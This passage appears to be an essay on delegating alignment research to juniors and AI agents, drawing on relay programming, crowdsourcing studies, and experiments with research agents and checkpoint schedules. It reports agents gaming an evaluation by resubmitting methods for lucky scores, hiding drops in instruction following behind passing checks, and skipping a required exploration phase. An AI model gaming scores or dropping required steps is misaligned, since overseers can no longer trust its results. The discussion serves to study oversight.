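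A harder problem is that alignment researchers disagree about which questions matter, so two leads can carefully specify incompatible tasks. Another commenter, aysja, argued that outsourcing doesn't work well before a field has settled on its basic questions, because people can't specify questions they don't yet know to ask. Even a lead's list of open problems can quickly become outdated, as Nanda's did.

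### Handing fragments to people without context

Ought, a research organization, tested an extreme way of dividing intellectual work in an experiment called relay programming. Each participant worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then passed it on with written notes. The next person had only the problem and the notes. Some people spent their turns tidying up what others had written and listing clear next steps. Some problems seemed too hard to solve in ten-minute pieces.

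The limit comes from the time it takes to catch up. If reading the notes takes four minutes of a ten-minute turn, six remain for new work. Once reading them takes all ten, progress stops no matter how many people join. Shortening the notes helps, but someone has to judge which details the next person won't need. A junior on a three-month project can spend a week reading and still have most of her time left, so relay programming is a much harsher test than anything a lead would impose. The test suggests that fragments should take much longer to complete than to understand.

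Written plans can also hinder complex work. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2014) proposed assembling paid online experts into teams for design and engineering, with modular tasks and handoffs that software could manage. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) followed 22 workers in six teams, each with a web development project. The workflow helped people coordinate, but it often prevented them from adapting the plan when the work called for it. The paper concluded that this may be a basic limit on using fixed workflows for complex work.

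The teams' work failed the stability test because designing a website raises questions that nobody foresaw. The members were skilled, so lack of ability doesn't explain the problem. Six teams are too few to show how often this happens, and people who have just met online may be less willing to change a plan than members of the same laboratory. Contact with the person who set the task seems to help. According to the reading notes in 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, crowds completed complex tasks when the requester could give feedback and revise the workflow. Without that, they had only a limited idea of what the requester wanted.

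### AI agents as a test of a specification

An AI agent's work can show how much a written specification leaves out, because the agent can't pick up what the lead wants from casual conversation. Chen and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to reduce, one at a time, including sycophancy, deception and making claims that a source doesn't support. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours.

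The briefing defined the failure as a specific behavior, named the benchmarks and the model's current scores, and explained how the overall score worked. It also listed hard rules, such as not using benchmark data for training. It warned that another benchmark, which the agents would never see, would test whether the improvement generalized. This is close to an ideal specification, and people had done all the work needed to produce it.

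For every failure, the top-scoring method also improved the model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the people could not see a result and try again.

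With the goal and the check fixed, starting the agents from a human expert's suggestion about method made no clear difference in a comparison of 30 runs with a suggestion and 30 without. The experiment didn't test whether an expert's help is needed to choose the goal or build the check.

The checks had gaps. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. With their sample sizes, a method could lower a score by roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, and on five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A lead who saw only that a method had passed would miss these drops. When the researchers required more novel methods for sycophancy, the benchmark score held up but the model did worse in open-ended conversations designed to provoke the behavior.

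The researchers also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Agents did much worse on a less specified task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central question of two unpublished papers and asked for a paper good enough for a top conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has seen before. The agents had six days, $3,000 for language model use, and separate funds for computing. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

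The agents began with sensible hypotheses, much like those of the human authors, but dropped them after small experiments on hand-picked or artificial data. In the personas project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither agent started over.

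The two studies used the same AI model, so a difference in model capability can't explain the different results. The tasks in the second study fail all four tests to some degree. "Good enough for a top conference" is hard to define, an expert needs a long time to judge it, much of the standard is unwritten, and the plan needed to change after the early results. But the studies also differ in other ways. For example, Chen and colleagues' agents only had to improve a score, and that might not have produced a publishable paper either.

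Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and had their own way of answering the question. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. A repeat of the tabular data project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, though this agent, unlike the first, used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they published the reviews so that others can check their interpretation.

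OpenAI's account of its own research falls between these two cases. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reports that it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

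People often had to step in even on tasks that the agents completed successfully, including over half of those that would take a person four to eight hours. By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets this ratio as the amount of work handed over, not the number of researchers that agents could replace.

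These are OpenAI's measurements of its own systems, and they cover AI research in general rather than alignment. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Tasks that are hard to check are more likely to be excluded for this reason, so the remaining sample probably makes delegation look easier than it is.

### What carries over to human juniors

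If an agent fails because a specification left something out, a junior may fail for the same reason. A lead could test a specification by giving it to an agent for an afternoon and reading what comes back. If the agent optimizes something silly, the lead should rule that out in the junior's version. A junior's work also needs checks outside the junior's control, since people too can rerun an experiment until the result looks better.

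An agent's success is weaker evidence of what a junior researcher could do. Chen and colleagues' agents could try about 150 methods, while a person might manage five in a few months. A poor starting idea does little harm across 150 attempts, but when there are only five, advice on where to begin could decide whether the project works. The finding that agents didn't benefit from human ideas is therefore not a good reason to leave juniors without guidance. The agents also started from a literature survey that other agents had written, and they did worse in a single trial without it.

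Agents' failures are also not a perfect guide to how junior researchers would fail. Kirgis and colleagues attribute some of the broken rules to the agents losing track of instructions over a long run. Most junior researchers would remember a page limit and notice that they had four days left. They can also ask whether an objection is fatal, and they take what they learn to the next project.

Cost may affect juniors more than any of this. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the computing for experiments. If agents get the best-specified tasks, juniors will be left with work that needs more direction and fewer easy tasks through which to earn a lead's trust.

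### Between constant direction and none

A junior researcher who works without constant direction may go a week without asking anything, but the lead still sets the goal and judges the result. With no direction at all, nobody else sets the goal or judges the result. Carlsmith makes the same distinction for AI, using "hand-off" only for cases where people no longer play a meaningful role in the quality or safety of the research. He also describes an arrangement short of that, in which the AI works on its own while people evaluate the work and step in only if they find a problem.

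**Checkpoints** are the simplest arrangement of this kind. How often a lead should check depends on how often a project goes wrong. Suppose a check costs the equivalent of $k$ junior hours, counting the lead's time as more valuable, and the junior takes a wrong turn on average once every $d$ working days. If checks come every $T$ days, each wrong turn wastes about $T/2$ days, or $4T$ hours of an eight-hour day. The total cost per day is

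$$\frac{k}{T} + \frac{4T}{d},$$

which is lowest at $T^{*}=\sqrt{kd/4}$. If the lead's hour is worth four of the junior's, a one-hour check has $k=4$, and the best interval is $\sqrt{d}$. With a wrong turn every 20 working days, that is about four and a half days, close to the weekly meetings that most alignment programs use. With a wrong turn every five days, it is a little over two days, and with one every 80 days, about nine.

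These numbers are invented, but the square root means that making a task four times more predictable only doubles the time a junior can work alone. The calculation assumes that the lead will recognize a wrong turn when checking the work. If the lead can't, meeting more often won't help.

Checks are more useful just before a step that takes a lot of work or can't be undone than on a fixed schedule. In the sycophancy project, the lead could look at the first 20 test items before the junior writes 500, the untrained model's scores before any training, and the results table before anyone drafts a conclusion.

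**Written decision rules** let a junior handle foreseeable problems without asking. The lead might write that the junior should find harder questions if the untrained model almost never caves, and should stop and call a meeting if the trained model disagrees with correct users more than 3 percentage points more often than before. Good rules also show which surprises would change the goal. They can't cover surprises the lead didn't foresee, so the junior also needs a general instruction to ask when a result makes the plan look pointless.

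Rules work better when they are enforced. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but another agent could waive the requirement, and both stopped exploring early. Chen and colleagues' evaluation program would not score any method that hadn't passed review. Before training a model, each agent also had to write a short paper describing and justifying its method, and it couldn't change the paper afterward. A junior could do the same in a page, and the lead would find misunderstandings before the junior used any computing time.

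**Peer review among juniors** replaces some of the lead's checking. One junior can keep the hidden test data for another's project, rerun an analysis from the written instructions, or try to explain a result away. Sharing results may also help directly. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading one another's findings, the agents achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement in sycophancy, down from 23.3%, though this compares only one run of each kind.

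Juniors who trained together may overlook the same problem, and they may be reluctant to say that a friend's project has failed. Like the AI reviewers, they may also list a fatal flaw as the seventh of twelve comments. A lead can ask each reviewer to name the one objection that would change the conclusion and propose an experiment that would settle it. She can then judge these objections instead of rereading the whole project, although she will still miss anything that both juniors overlooked.
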